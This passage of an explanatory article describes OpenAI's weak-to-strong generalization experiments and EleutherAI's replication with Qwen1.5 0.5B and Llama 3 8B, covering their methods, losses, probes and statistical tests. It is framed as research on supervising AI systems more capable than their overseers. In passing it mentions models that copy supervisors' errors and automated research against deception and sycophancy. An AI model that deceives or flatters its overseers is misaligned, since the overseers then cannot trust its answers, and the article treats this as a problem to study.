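# EleutherAI's 2024 replication of weak-to-strong generalization

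## What OpenAI tested in 2023, and why

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable model trained on a less capable model's answers to become better at the task than the less capable model. OpenAI researchers reported this effect for large language models in December 2023. In 2024, the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language part of OpenAI's experiments. The team found the basic effect on all 21 datasets that could show it, but its attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed.

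OpenAI's researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers even though correct ones were available, which is not normally done. They did it because they expected a future in which people would lack correct answers and would be less capable than the models they were training.

### Supervising something smarter than the supervisor

In 2023 developers steered chat models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works well as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant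 answers questions about it honestly. Developers could still train on human ratings, but the open question is how the resulting model would behave where the raters were wrong or had nothing useful to say.

OpenAI gave the name superalignment to the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than the people who supervise them. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, the company announced a team to solve it within four years, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, align it, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do the rest of the research. Weak-to-strong methods were candidates for aligning this automated researcher. Burns and colleagues doubted that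 human feedback would be enough, because they expected the system to surpass people in important respects already.

The main alternative was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate the output of other AI systems. In the essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike wrote that he expected to use both. He disliked that relying on weak-to-strong generalization for tasks nobody can check means taking a "leap of faith on generalization".

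The paper was the team's first. OpenAI announced it on 14 December in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), along with open-source code and a $10 million grants programme run with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The programme, described in OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered labs, nonprofits and individual researchers between $100,000 and $2 million each, with weak-to-strong generalization listed first among its research directions. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024.

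The team had disbanded by then. *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) reported on 17 May that OpenAI had folded the work into its other research groups and that both leaders had left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) put the remaining staff at about 25 and cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got anything close to the promised computing power. Leike joined a rival company, Anthropic, where his new team's list of research topics again included weak-to-strong generalization (Fortune, 2024).

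The automated alignment researcher now exists in a limited form. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods beat those that 28 experienced human researchers developed in up to eight hours. (Kirchner had also worked on the OpenAI paper.) But public benchmarks can score those failures, and the problem OpenAI studied in 2023 remains unsolved for work that only a fallible human can judge.

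### Three models and one ratio

OpenAI had no superhuman model to supervise, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. The researchers had the correct labels, or ground truth, so they could measure how well the large model performed when trained without them.

Take SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers pair each question with one candidate answer, and a model has to give the probability that the answer is correct. They split the data in half and build three models:

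1. The weak supervisor starts as a small pretrained model, which so far has only learned to predict text. The researchers fine-tune it (train it further) on the ground truth of the first half. Then it makes predictions for the second half. These predictions, as probabilities such as 0.7 and not as a plain yes or no, are the weak labels.
2. The strong student starts as a larger pretrained model. The researchers fine-tune it on the second half with the weak labels, so that it never sees the ground truth.
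3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model, and this one does train on ground truth. Its score stands for what the larger model can do with perfect supervision.

All three models then face a separate test set, where the researchers score them against the ground truth. Burns and colleagues boil the three scores down to one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

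If the weak supervisor scores 0.80, the student 0.86 and the ceiling 0.90, then PGR is (0.86 − 0.80) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. The student has closed 60% of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, 1 means that it matched the ceiling, and a negative value means that it did worse than its supervisor. PGR is unstable when the supervisor and ceiling score almost the same, because it is divided by the difference between them. If the ceiling in this example were 0.81, a change of 0.005 in the student's score would change PGR by 0.5.

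### Why a student should beat its supervisor at all

On the face of it, the student shouldn't outperform its supervisor, because training pushes it to match the weak labels, including the supervisor's mistakes. A student that matched them perfectly would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expect that outcome from basic training on unlimited data. Earlier theoretical work on alignment had raised the same worry, that a model trained on human judgments might learn to predict what a human would say, errors included, when its developers wanted its best answer.

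The case for optimism rests on pretraining. A large model that has processed a great deal of text probably already has some internal representation of whether an answer to a science question is right, so it only has to learn from the labels which concept to use, not the science itself. The supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the large model is unlikely to have learned in pretraining, and it would have to learn that pattern from a limited number of examples. Burns and colleagues call a concept salient when the pretrained model already represents it in a way that makes it easy to pick up. In EleutherAI's Bayesian terms, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

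Several of OpenAI's side experiments fit this account. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Another experiment tested how linearly a model represents the right answer, which is one possible measure of saliency. The researchers used ground-truth labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On the large model before any fine-tuning, the probe reached 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on ground truth. The probe reached 78% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the correct concept easier for the probe to detect.

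The kind of error the supervisor makes matters too. In a simplified version of the SciQ task, the researchers gave the supervisor only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. The student barely improved on those predictions. The researchers then made weak labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. These errors had no pattern to copy, and the student did far better than its labels. How learnable a supervisor's errors are may therefore matter as much as how many it makes.

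Later work supports the emphasis on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) combines a theoretical analysis with tests on hundreds of language-model checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. Weak-to-strong generalization was absent early in pretraining and emerged later in a fairly distinct transition.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

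Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute varies by a factor of ten million. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

The best results came from 22 public language datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, all in yes-or-no form. With basic weak-to-strong training, a single round of fine-tuning on the weak labels, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had been trained with many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with supervisor size and with student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is encouraging because the team was worried about models outgrowing their human supervisors.

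The trend reversed on chess puzzles from the website Lichess, where the models had to name the best first move. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew, and with the smallest supervisors it was near zero. Some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without any fine-tuning on puzzles.

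The method did worst in the third setting, reward modelling, which is the closest of the three to real alignment work. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and developers use it to train the chatbot. On OpenAI's ChatGPT preference data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues did not know why the results were so much worse than on the language tasks, and listed this as an open question.

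The researchers also tried to increase the gains. They found a method that worked in each setting, but no single method worked in all three. On the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective, which EleutherAI calls the log-confidence loss. It rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but was slightly harmful for smaller students. While developing their methods, the researchers repeatedly checked them against ground truth, which real supervisors of a superhuman model could not do. However, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process, so the increase to nearly 80% is unlikely to be due only to tuning.

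Small steps in model size worked for chess but large ones didn't, so the researchers used bootstrapping, which replaced one large step with three smaller ones. The weak supervisor labelled data for a somewhat larger model, that model labelled fresh data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size instead of levelling off as it had before. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with reward models.

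The researchers tried to raise saliency directly in the reward model experiments. Before the weak-to-strong step, they fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers in the preference data, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so better preparation alone doesn't explain the gain.

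### Where the analogy is weak

Burns and colleagues named two ways their setup differs from the real problem, and both make the results look better than they should.

The first is that a future model may find it much easier to imitate people than GPT-4 found it to imitate a small language model. Pretraining consists largely of predicting what people write, so human errors may be highly salient to the student in a way that a small model's errors are not. The researchers tested an extreme version of this by appending the supervisor's verdict to every question, in words to the effect of "I think this is correct", which made copying trivial. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 under basic training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the log-confidence loss. If human supervision of a superhuman model resembles this case more than the main experiments, most of the encouraging results on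 the language tasks would not carry over.

The second is leakage from pretraining. GPT-4's training text contains human-level answers to human-level questions, very likely including some much like those in SciQ, so the student had in effect already seen the performance that the researchers wanted to elicit. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to train on, so whatever it knows beyond the human level may be harder to elicit.

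In a side experiment, the researchers used labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier, to train a much better vision model that had learned from images alone and had never seen a category label. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect does not depend on the student having seen the answers beforehand, at least for sorting photographs into categories, which is a task people do well.

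## How EleutherAI repeated the experiment, and the effect it confirmed

Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun these experiments exactly, because OpenAI had not published the weights of its GPT-4 family and its preference data was proprietary. Burns and colleagues had also replaced the names of the language datasets in their plots with numbers in random order, for confidentiality, so outsiders could not compare results dataset by dataset. Outsiders could only apply the same method to other models and see whether the effect recurred.

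Adam Scherlis, Alex Mallen, Lucia Quirke and Nora Belrose repeated OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment in 2024, and EleutherAI published their results in a blog post, *Experiments in weak-to-strong generalization*. In October of that year, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, by Mallen and Belrose (2024), cited the post as a follow-up to OpenAI's work. That paper used the same two models as the post and was partly funded by OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants.

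The team released its code as w2s, which builds partly on the code that Burns and colleagues had made public. A user picks a dataset and can switch on any of the modified methods with an extra option. The code saves the supervisor's predictions and the ceiling's results for later runs to reuse. When two methods share these files, any difference in their PGR comes only from the students.

### Models, data and training

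The weak supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The strong student and the strong ceiling were copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The team chose these models because it wanted to study the effect in models that anyone can download.

It divided each dataset into four parts:

| Part | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
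| Weak training set | Ground truth | Training the supervisor |
| Strong training set | Weak labels | Training the student |
| Validation set | Weak labels | Deciding when to stop training the student |
| Test set | Ground truth | Scoring all the models |

The supervisor and the student need separate training sets because a supervisor could repeat memorised answers on examples it had trained on, making its labels more accurate than its real ability would allow. For example, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran their own experiments with w2s in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They randomly split 10,000 training examples per dataset in half between the supervisor and the student, and set aside 1,000 examples for validation and 5,000 for testing.

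EleutherAI fine-tuned all the models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, ordinary fine-tuning would adjust all 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting EleutherAI used, LoRA learns one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together, the two matrices contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

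Goel and colleagues used LoRA to save money, and EleutherAI probably had the same reason. But LoRA may itself favour weak-to-strong generalization, because a student that can change only a little has less room to pick up its supervisor's particular mistakes. EleutherAI reported no comparison with full fine-tuning that would settle this.

Each model made up to three passes (epochs) through its training data, which Goel and colleagues found were enough for the training and validation losses to level off. The model's weights were updated after every 32 examples. To fit this into memory, the code processed the examples one at a time and added up their adjustments before each update.

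The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the larger model. Both rates rose during the first 40 updates and then fell along a cosine curve. Mallen and Belrose used the same rates for these models, and had tuned them with ground-truth labels on Amazon product reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The rates in the replication probably come from the same tuning. If so, the team used some ground truth to prepare the experiment, and later tested on BoolQ among other datasets. This is unlikely to have affected the result much, because a learning rate carries almost no information about which answers are right.

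### The default loss was not the plain one

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from its target. Yes-or-no tasks usually use cross-entropy, which grows as the model's probability moves away from the label. OpenAI's basic students trained on cross-entropy alone. EleutherAI added OpenAI's log-confidence term by default, with a weight (α) of 0.5.

At that weight, the student's target is the average of the weak label and the student's current prediction after that prediction is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the weak label for an answer is 0.3 and the student predicts 0.8, which rounds to 1. Plain cross-entropy would pull the student down towards 0.3. With the added term, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can keep much of its disagreement with the weak label.

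The "basic" student in most of EleutherAI's comparisons was already trained with the extra loss term that had worked best for OpenAI on language tasks. A new method that failed to beat this student might still have beaten one trained on plain cross-entropy. The term probably made little difference for these models, since OpenAI saw large gains from it only when the student was far larger than its supervisor.

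### Stopping without the right answers

A student can get worse if it trains for too long. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student improve and then decline before finishing its first pass through the data. The student was learning the kinds of mistakes its supervisor made. Memorising individual examples is an unlikely cause, because it usually takes several passes.

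EleutherAI used early stopping, a common safeguard against overtraining. The team scored the student on a validation set during training and used the scores to decide when to stop. Like the training labels, the validation labels were the supervisor's predictions, so the scores measured agreement with the supervisor. This check could detect when a student began to memorise its training examples, but not when it was learning the supervisor's mistakes, because the validation labels contained the same kind of mistakes and the student's score would keep rising.

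Checking against ground truth would solve this, but Burns and colleagues called it cheating, because real supervisors of a superhuman model could not do it. They measured the benefit anyway. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to ground truth raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by about 10 points over stopping on weak labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

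The log-confidence loss made the choice of stopping point less important. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, choosing the stopping point with ground-truth labels beat choosing it with weak labels by about 15 points under the plain loss, but only about 5 under the log-confidence loss. EleutherAI's students may well have performed better earlier in training than when the team scored them, but with this loss the difference was probably small.

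### Ranking answers instead of counting them

OpenAI scored its language models by accuracy, the share of test questions they got right. EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

ROC AUC and accuracy can differ a great deal. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 to two correct answers, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two incorrect ones. Its ROC AUC is 1 because both correct answers rank above both incorrect ones. But if every probability below 0.5 counts as a no, all four answers are rejected and its accuracy is 50%. ROC AUC measures how well a model separates correct answers from incorrect ones, even when its probabilities are all too low or too high. This suits an experiment about what a student model has learned, but it means EleutherAI's PGR values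 are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

### The effect appeared on all 21 informative datasets

EleutherAI started from OpenAI's 22 language datasets. It used SciQ twice, once with a supporting passage for each question and once without, and added two datasets of its own, for a total of 25. On four of these, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. The four were OpenBookQA (school science questions) and three of the four datasets OpenAI had taken from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. Such scores are surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, and the yes-or-no versions of these datasets may have accidentally revealed the answers. The team left all four out of its other results.

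The student beat its supervisor on each of the remaining 21 datasets, so PGR was above 0 on all of them. If the two models were equally good, the student would win all 21 times by luck about once in two million attempts. The 21 results aren't fully independent, since two come from SciQ and all come from the same pair of pretrained models, but luck is still not a plausible explanation.

It is harder to say how large the effect was on a given dataset, because PGR becomes unreliable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor scores 0.90, the ceiling is 0.91 and the student scores 0.905. PGR is then 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. If the student's score is uncertain by 0.01 either way, it could be between 0.895 and 0.915, and PGR between −0.5 and 1.5, so the student could appear to do worse than its supervisor or better than the ceiling. With a supervisor at 0.80, a ceiling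 at 0.90 and a student at 0.85, the same uncertainty gives a PGR between 0.4 and 0.6.

An uncertainty of 0.01 is realistic. Mallen and Belrose repeated their runs with three random seeds, which change chance details such as the order of the examples. The standard deviation of their average accuracy was about one percentage point with a budget of about 4,000 correct labels, and mostly two or three points with smaller budgets. The supervisor's and ceiling's scores are also uncertain. If the ceiling's score fell slightly below the supervisor's by chance, a student that beat its supervisor would get a negative PGR.

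HellaSwag, in which a model judges how a short scene continues, may be a dataset with little gap between the weak and strong models. Goel and colleagues dropped it because their weak and strong models often scored below 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and they described this as consistent with EleutherAI's results. Two models that both score close to chance can't differ much in accuracy. EleutherAI kept HellaSwag among its 21 datasets.

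This does little to weaken the main finding, which depends on the student outperforming its supervisor every time, not on the size of any one ratio. It matters more when comparing two training methods, because the largest differences on a chart of PGR values can come from the datasets with the smallest performance gaps, where the methods are hardest to distinguish.

### How much of OpenAI's work this covers

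The replication kept the central idea of the language experiments and changed many of the details:

| | OpenAI | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Many sizes from the GPT-4 family | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B |
| Supervisor and student share pretraining data | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Whole model | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Epochs | 2 | 3 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Default loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with log-confidence term |
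| Early stopping | On weak labels | On weak labels |
| Metric | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
| Language datasets | 22 | 25, of which 21 informative |

Some of these changes make the positive result more convincing. OpenAI's supervisors and students had the same general architecture and pretraining data, so the effect could have depended on that similarity. EleutherAI also found the effect when the supervisor and student came from different companies.

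But EleutherAI tested only one pair of models, so it could not check OpenAI's most encouraging observation on language tasks, that PGR rose as students grew. The team estimated where its pair would fall on OpenAI's scale by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of model size. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute and Qwen1.5 0.5B about 1/16,000,000, close to the smallest model OpenAI tested. These figures are rough because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. Developers also now train small models on far more text than the second assumption implies, so Llama 3 8B probably belongs higher on the scale. It is still well below the largest students, where OpenAI saw its best results.

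EleutherAI did not repeat the chess or reward-model experiments, the two settings where OpenAI's basic method had done worse. An exact repeat of the reward-model work would have required OpenAI's private data. The chess puzzles are public, but the GPT-4 family's pretraining data included many chess games, so a fair comparison would need open models pretrained on similar data. EleutherAI also left out bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning.

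## The attempts to improve on the basic method

Most of EleutherAI's attempts to strengthen the effect followed from its Bayesian account of it. On this account, the weak labels favour the rule "answer as the supervisor would", but pretraining has given the student a prior that favours the rule "answer correctly".

In Bayesian statistics, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data are the prior odds times the strength of the evidence. Suppose the student's pretraining favours the correct rule by 1,000 to 1, and the weak labels favour the supervisor's rule by 100 to 1. The correct rule is still ahead by 10 to 1. Twice as many labels would favour the supervisor's rule by 100 × 100 = 10,000 to 1, putting it ahead by 10 to 1. Fine-tuning doesn't literally compute such odds, but the example shows why more training on weak labels can make a student worse.

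Regularization limits how closely a model fits its training data. Statisticians interpret many regularization methods as priors, or assumptions made before seeing the data. A penalty on large weights, for example, amounts to assuming that the weights are small. EleutherAI looked for changes to training that would give the student's prior more influence relative to the labels.

The obvious way to keep the student from imitating weak labels is to limit how far fine-tuning can move it from its pretrained state. Burns and colleagues had already tried this with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and LoRA at various ranks. They also tried fitting a probe before fine-tuning the rest of the model, to protect what it had learned in pretraining. None of these methods significantly improved on ordinary fine-tuning,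 although the researchers had not tuned each one carefully. The LoRA result makes it less likely that the effect EleutherAI found was a by-product of using LoRA. Burns and colleagues suggested that the methods didn't help because their students were already poor at imitating weak labels, so there was little imitation to prevent.

### Retraining the student on its own labels

In strong-to-strong training, the trained student relabels the strong training set, and a fresh copy of the same pretrained model trains on the new labels. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor on that set, the fresh copy trains on better labels than the student did. It should do no worse than the first student if it imitates those labels perfectly, and better if it corrects some of the remaining mistakes, as the first student corrected its supervisor's.

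EleutherAI ran two rounds of relabelling on each dataset. Performance did not consistently improve on that of the original student.

A likely reason is that the second copy has the same prior as the first. The mistakes left in the new labels are the ones Llama 3 8B learned the first time, and an identical model is no better equipped to avoid them. The student also relabelled the examples it had trained on, so some of its new labels may repeat the weak ones. Bootstrapping avoids both problems because each step uses a larger model and fresh data.

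More rounds might not help either. EleutherAI expected that after many rounds the student would converge on whatever rule is most salient to it, even if that rule is unrelated to the task. A stronger prior helps only while the labels still have enough influence for the student to learn the right concept.

### Changing the loss

The next group of attempts left the labels alone and changed how the student learns from them. Let p be the student's probability that an answer is correct and q the target. Cross-entropy is then

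CE(p, q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Basic training uses plain cross-entropy with the weak label w as the target. The gradient on the student's raw score, which the model converts into a probability p, is p − w. If the student predicts 0.7 and the weak label is 0.4, the gradient is 0.3, which pushes the score down.

The log-confidence loss mixes this target with h, the student's own rounded prediction:

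L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, h) = CE(p, (1 − α)w + αh)

Suppose the weak label is 0.4 and the student predicts 0.7. With α = 0.5 and a rounding threshold of 0.5, the student's prediction rounds up to 1. The combined target is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, which equals the student's prediction, so the loss doesn't move the student towards the weak label.

In practice the threshold varies with the student's predictions. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch rounds up to 1, and EleutherAI used the median of the latest 32 predictions. Both methods assume that about half of the answers are correct, which should make the student less likely to drift towards the same answer for everything. A varying threshold can also reverse the effect on a single example. If the median were 0.75, the student's 0.7 would round down to 0 and the target would be 0.2, so the downward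 pull on the student's prediction (0.5) would be stronger than under plain cross-entropy.

OpenAI also phased the term in by raising α from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

EleutherAI's second variant, the entropy loss, leaves the student's prediction unrounded:

L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · H(p), where H(p) = CE(p, p)

H(p) is the entropy of the prediction. It is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero as the prediction approaches 0 or 1, so this loss also rewards confidence. The difference shows up when the student is undecided. With a weak label of 0.4, α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the pulls work out as follows:

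| Student's prediction | Cross-entropy | Log-confidence loss | Entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 down | none | 0.06 down |
| 0.55 | 0.15 down | 0.15 up | 0.05 down |

If a student gives "correct" a probability of 0.55, only slightly above even, and the weak label is "incorrect", the log-confidence loss pushes the probability higher, away from the label. With the entropy loss, the probability still moves toward the label, but slowly.

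The third variant, the confidence-window loss, is plain cross-entropy against the weak labels, computed only on examples where the student is unsure. Training skips any example on which the student's prediction is further from 0.5 than a limit t, which EleutherAI set to the median confidence of the weak labels. If that median were 0.3, training would skip every example that the student scores above 0.8 or below 0.2.

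EleutherAI found none of the three losses convincingly better than cross-entropy. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier tried an entropy term and a term that rewarded squared distance from 0.5. Both looked helpful in early experiments with linear probes, but in fine-tuning they generally did worse than the log-confidence loss.

### Reading the answer from the activations

If the pretrained student already represents which answers are correct, fine-tuning may be unnecessary. A probe could read the answer from the model's activations, and the weak labels would be needed only to find that representation. EleutherAI took activations from layer 16 of 32 in the pretrained Llama 3 8B and fitted two kinds of probe to the weak labels.

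The k-nearest-neighbours probe scores an example by averaging the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. If correct answers lie close together and the supervisor's mistakes are scattered among them, the averaging removes the mistakes. The other probe, logistic regression, learns a weighted sum of the activations, with a penalty of 0.01 on large weights. Using more neighbours or a larger penalty strengthens regularization, which makes the probe depend more on broad patterns in the activations and less on individual labels.

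The team used the probes in three ways. It scored their predictions directly on the test set. It also trained the student on the probes' labels for the strong training set instead of the supervisor's labels. Finally, it used the probes to filter the training set, dropping the 10% of examples on which the probe's prediction differed most from the weak label.

The team also tried filtering with TopoFilter, an existing method for noisy labels. It links neighbouring examples that share a label, keeps only the largest connected group for each label, and then removes any remaining example whose neighbours mostly have a different label. On seven datasets, keeping only the largest groups alone removed more than 10% of the data.

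All of these methods did poorly compared with basic training. The probes occasionally beat the strong student, but on many datasets the results were bad, and a few PGR values were so low that EleutherAI cut them off its chart.

The team varied the number of neighbours, the penalty and the layer, but found no combination that was obviously better. They compared each probe's ROC AUC with that of the weak labels. Scores on a few datasets rose gradually beyond 50 neighbours, but most fell steadily. Logistic regression did best at a penalty of around 0.01, "when it works at all". Middle layers were slightly better than early or late ones. The search makes the negative result stronger because the team could see the scores against ground truth while choosing settings. The decline with more neighbours is also evidence against the idea behind the probes, since using more neighbours strengthens regularization,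 which should have helped if the activations mainly reflected the truth.

Probes on a pretrained model can do worse than fine-tuning even when their labels are perfect. OpenAI's probes averaged 72%, against 82% for fine-tuning. If the supervisor scored 75% on a task with those results, the probe's PGR would be (72 − 75) / (82 − 75), or about −0.43, even though all its training labels were correct. Burns and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the model on weak labels before fitting the probe, which had narrowed the gap between probes and fine-tuning. EleutherAI fitted its probes only to the pretrained model, so its results don't rule out this approach.

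Filtering avoids the handicap because the fine-tuned student still makes the final predictions, but the possible gain is limited. If 20% of the weak labels are wrong and a perfect filter removes 10% of the data, all of it mislabelled, the error rate falls to 10/90, or about 11%. A filter no better than chance leaves the error rate at 20% and discards a tenth of the data. A real filter may also remove difficult examples that the supervisor labelled correctly.

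OpenAI had tried a simpler filter, training the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped being useful once their accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

### Did the log-confidence loss help?

The log-confidence loss is the only one of these changes that EleutherAI thought might have helped consistently. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 informative datasets, but the improvement was not significant at the usual .05 level in either of the team's tests, a paired t-test (p = .135) and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = .079).

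A third test, a one-sided sign test that counts only wins and losses, looks far more favourable. If wins and losses were equally likely, the chance of at least 16 wins out of 21 would be about .013.

The three tests disagree because they give different weight to the size of each difference. The sign test ignores size, so a tiny win counts as much as a large loss. The t-test compares the average difference with how much the differences vary, so a few large losses can cancel many small wins. The Wilcoxon test is in between. It ranks the differences by size, from 1 (smallest) to 21 (largest), and adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately.

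A p-value of .079 implies that the five losses held about 75 of the 231 available rank points, for an average rank of about 15, while the 16 wins averaged just under 10. The loss term therefore helped more often than it hurt, but the harm tended to be larger. If EleutherAI compared PGR values, as its chart does, some of those large losses may come from datasets with only a small gap to recover.

Choosing the sign test now because it gives the smallest p-value would be misleading, since running three tests and reporting the best one produces "significant" results too often. The sign test also measures only whether the loss function helps more often than it hurts, while a developer would also want to know whether it helps on average.

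All three tests also assume that the datasets are independent, and they are not fully independent. If the 21 datasets were only as informative as 10 independent ones, a similar share of wins would be 8 out of 10, and the sign test would give a p-value of .055.

EleutherAI tested 12 variants, counting each round of relabelling, each loss and each use of each probe separately. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one reached p < .05. This is less of a concern for the log-confidence loss than it would be for a probe that unexpectedly did well, because OpenAI's results had already singled out that loss.

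Later comparisons are mixed too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit from more confident predictions. They prove that the student's expected cross-entropy against the truth is at most the supervisor's, minus a term for how much the two models disagree, plus the student's average entropy and a remainder. A more confident student has lower entropy, which lowers this limit if the other terms stay the same. But a student can become more confident without ranking any answer differently, which would change its cross-entropy without affecting its ROC AUC, the score EleutherAI used.

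Xu and colleagues compared the log-confidence loss with cross-entropy on preference data, using six pairs of models. The log-confidence loss did better for all six pairs on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, but for only one on CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmless answers. It did better in four of five comparisons on product reviews and images. These counts somewhat overstate the loss's advantage, because the researchers tried several settings for it and reported the best, while cross-entropy had no such settings. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reported a slight gain from the loss on CAI-Harmless with GPT-2 models and a smaller α of 0.2. All of these results, including EleutherAI's, are consistent with a small benefit that depends on the dataset.

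### Should it have helped at this scale?

EleutherAI argued that OpenAI's results gave little reason to expect the loss to have a larger effect. It estimated that Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B were near the bottom of the range OpenAI tested, where the loss had made little difference.

That estimate assumes that training text grows in proportion to model size, which is far from true for these models. Llama 3 8B has 1/250 of GPT-4's assumed two trillion parameters, so it would have been trained on 1/250 as much text. Meta reported training Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), so GPT-4 would have been trained on about 3,750 trillion, which is not credible.

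Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. If GPT-4 instead trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B did, then Llama 3 8B would have used about 1/250 of GPT-4's compute, rather than the roughly 1/60,000 that EleutherAI's method gives. Alibaba reported about 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5, which would put the 0.5B model at about 1/20,000 instead of 1/16,000,000. Both models would be much higher on OpenAI's scale. These fractions probably overstate their ability, since the same compute usually achieves less when it is used to train a very small model.

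The correction means that the student was probably not as close to the bottom of OpenAI's range as EleutherAI thought, so its size alone explains the small effect less well. But the correction also reduces the compute gap between student and supervisor from a factor of about 256 to about 80, which strengthens EleutherAI's argument about the gap, since OpenAI saw dramatic gains only across large gaps. Burns and colleagues also wrote in the public version of OpenAI's code that it gives results qualitatively similar to the paper's "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". A fairer test of the log-confidence loss would keep the 0.5B supervisor, use a much larger open model as the student, and repeat each run several times.

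## What later experiments and the superalignment plan make of the negative results

EleutherAI suggested that the new losses, the probes and the relabelling failed because basic weak-to-strong training "may already be close to eliciting everything" the student knows about these tasks. It is also possible that the student knew more and the team tried the wrong methods. Experiments on a single pair of models couldn't determine which explanation was right, but several later studies provide relevant evidence.

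### What a model knows and what it can still learn

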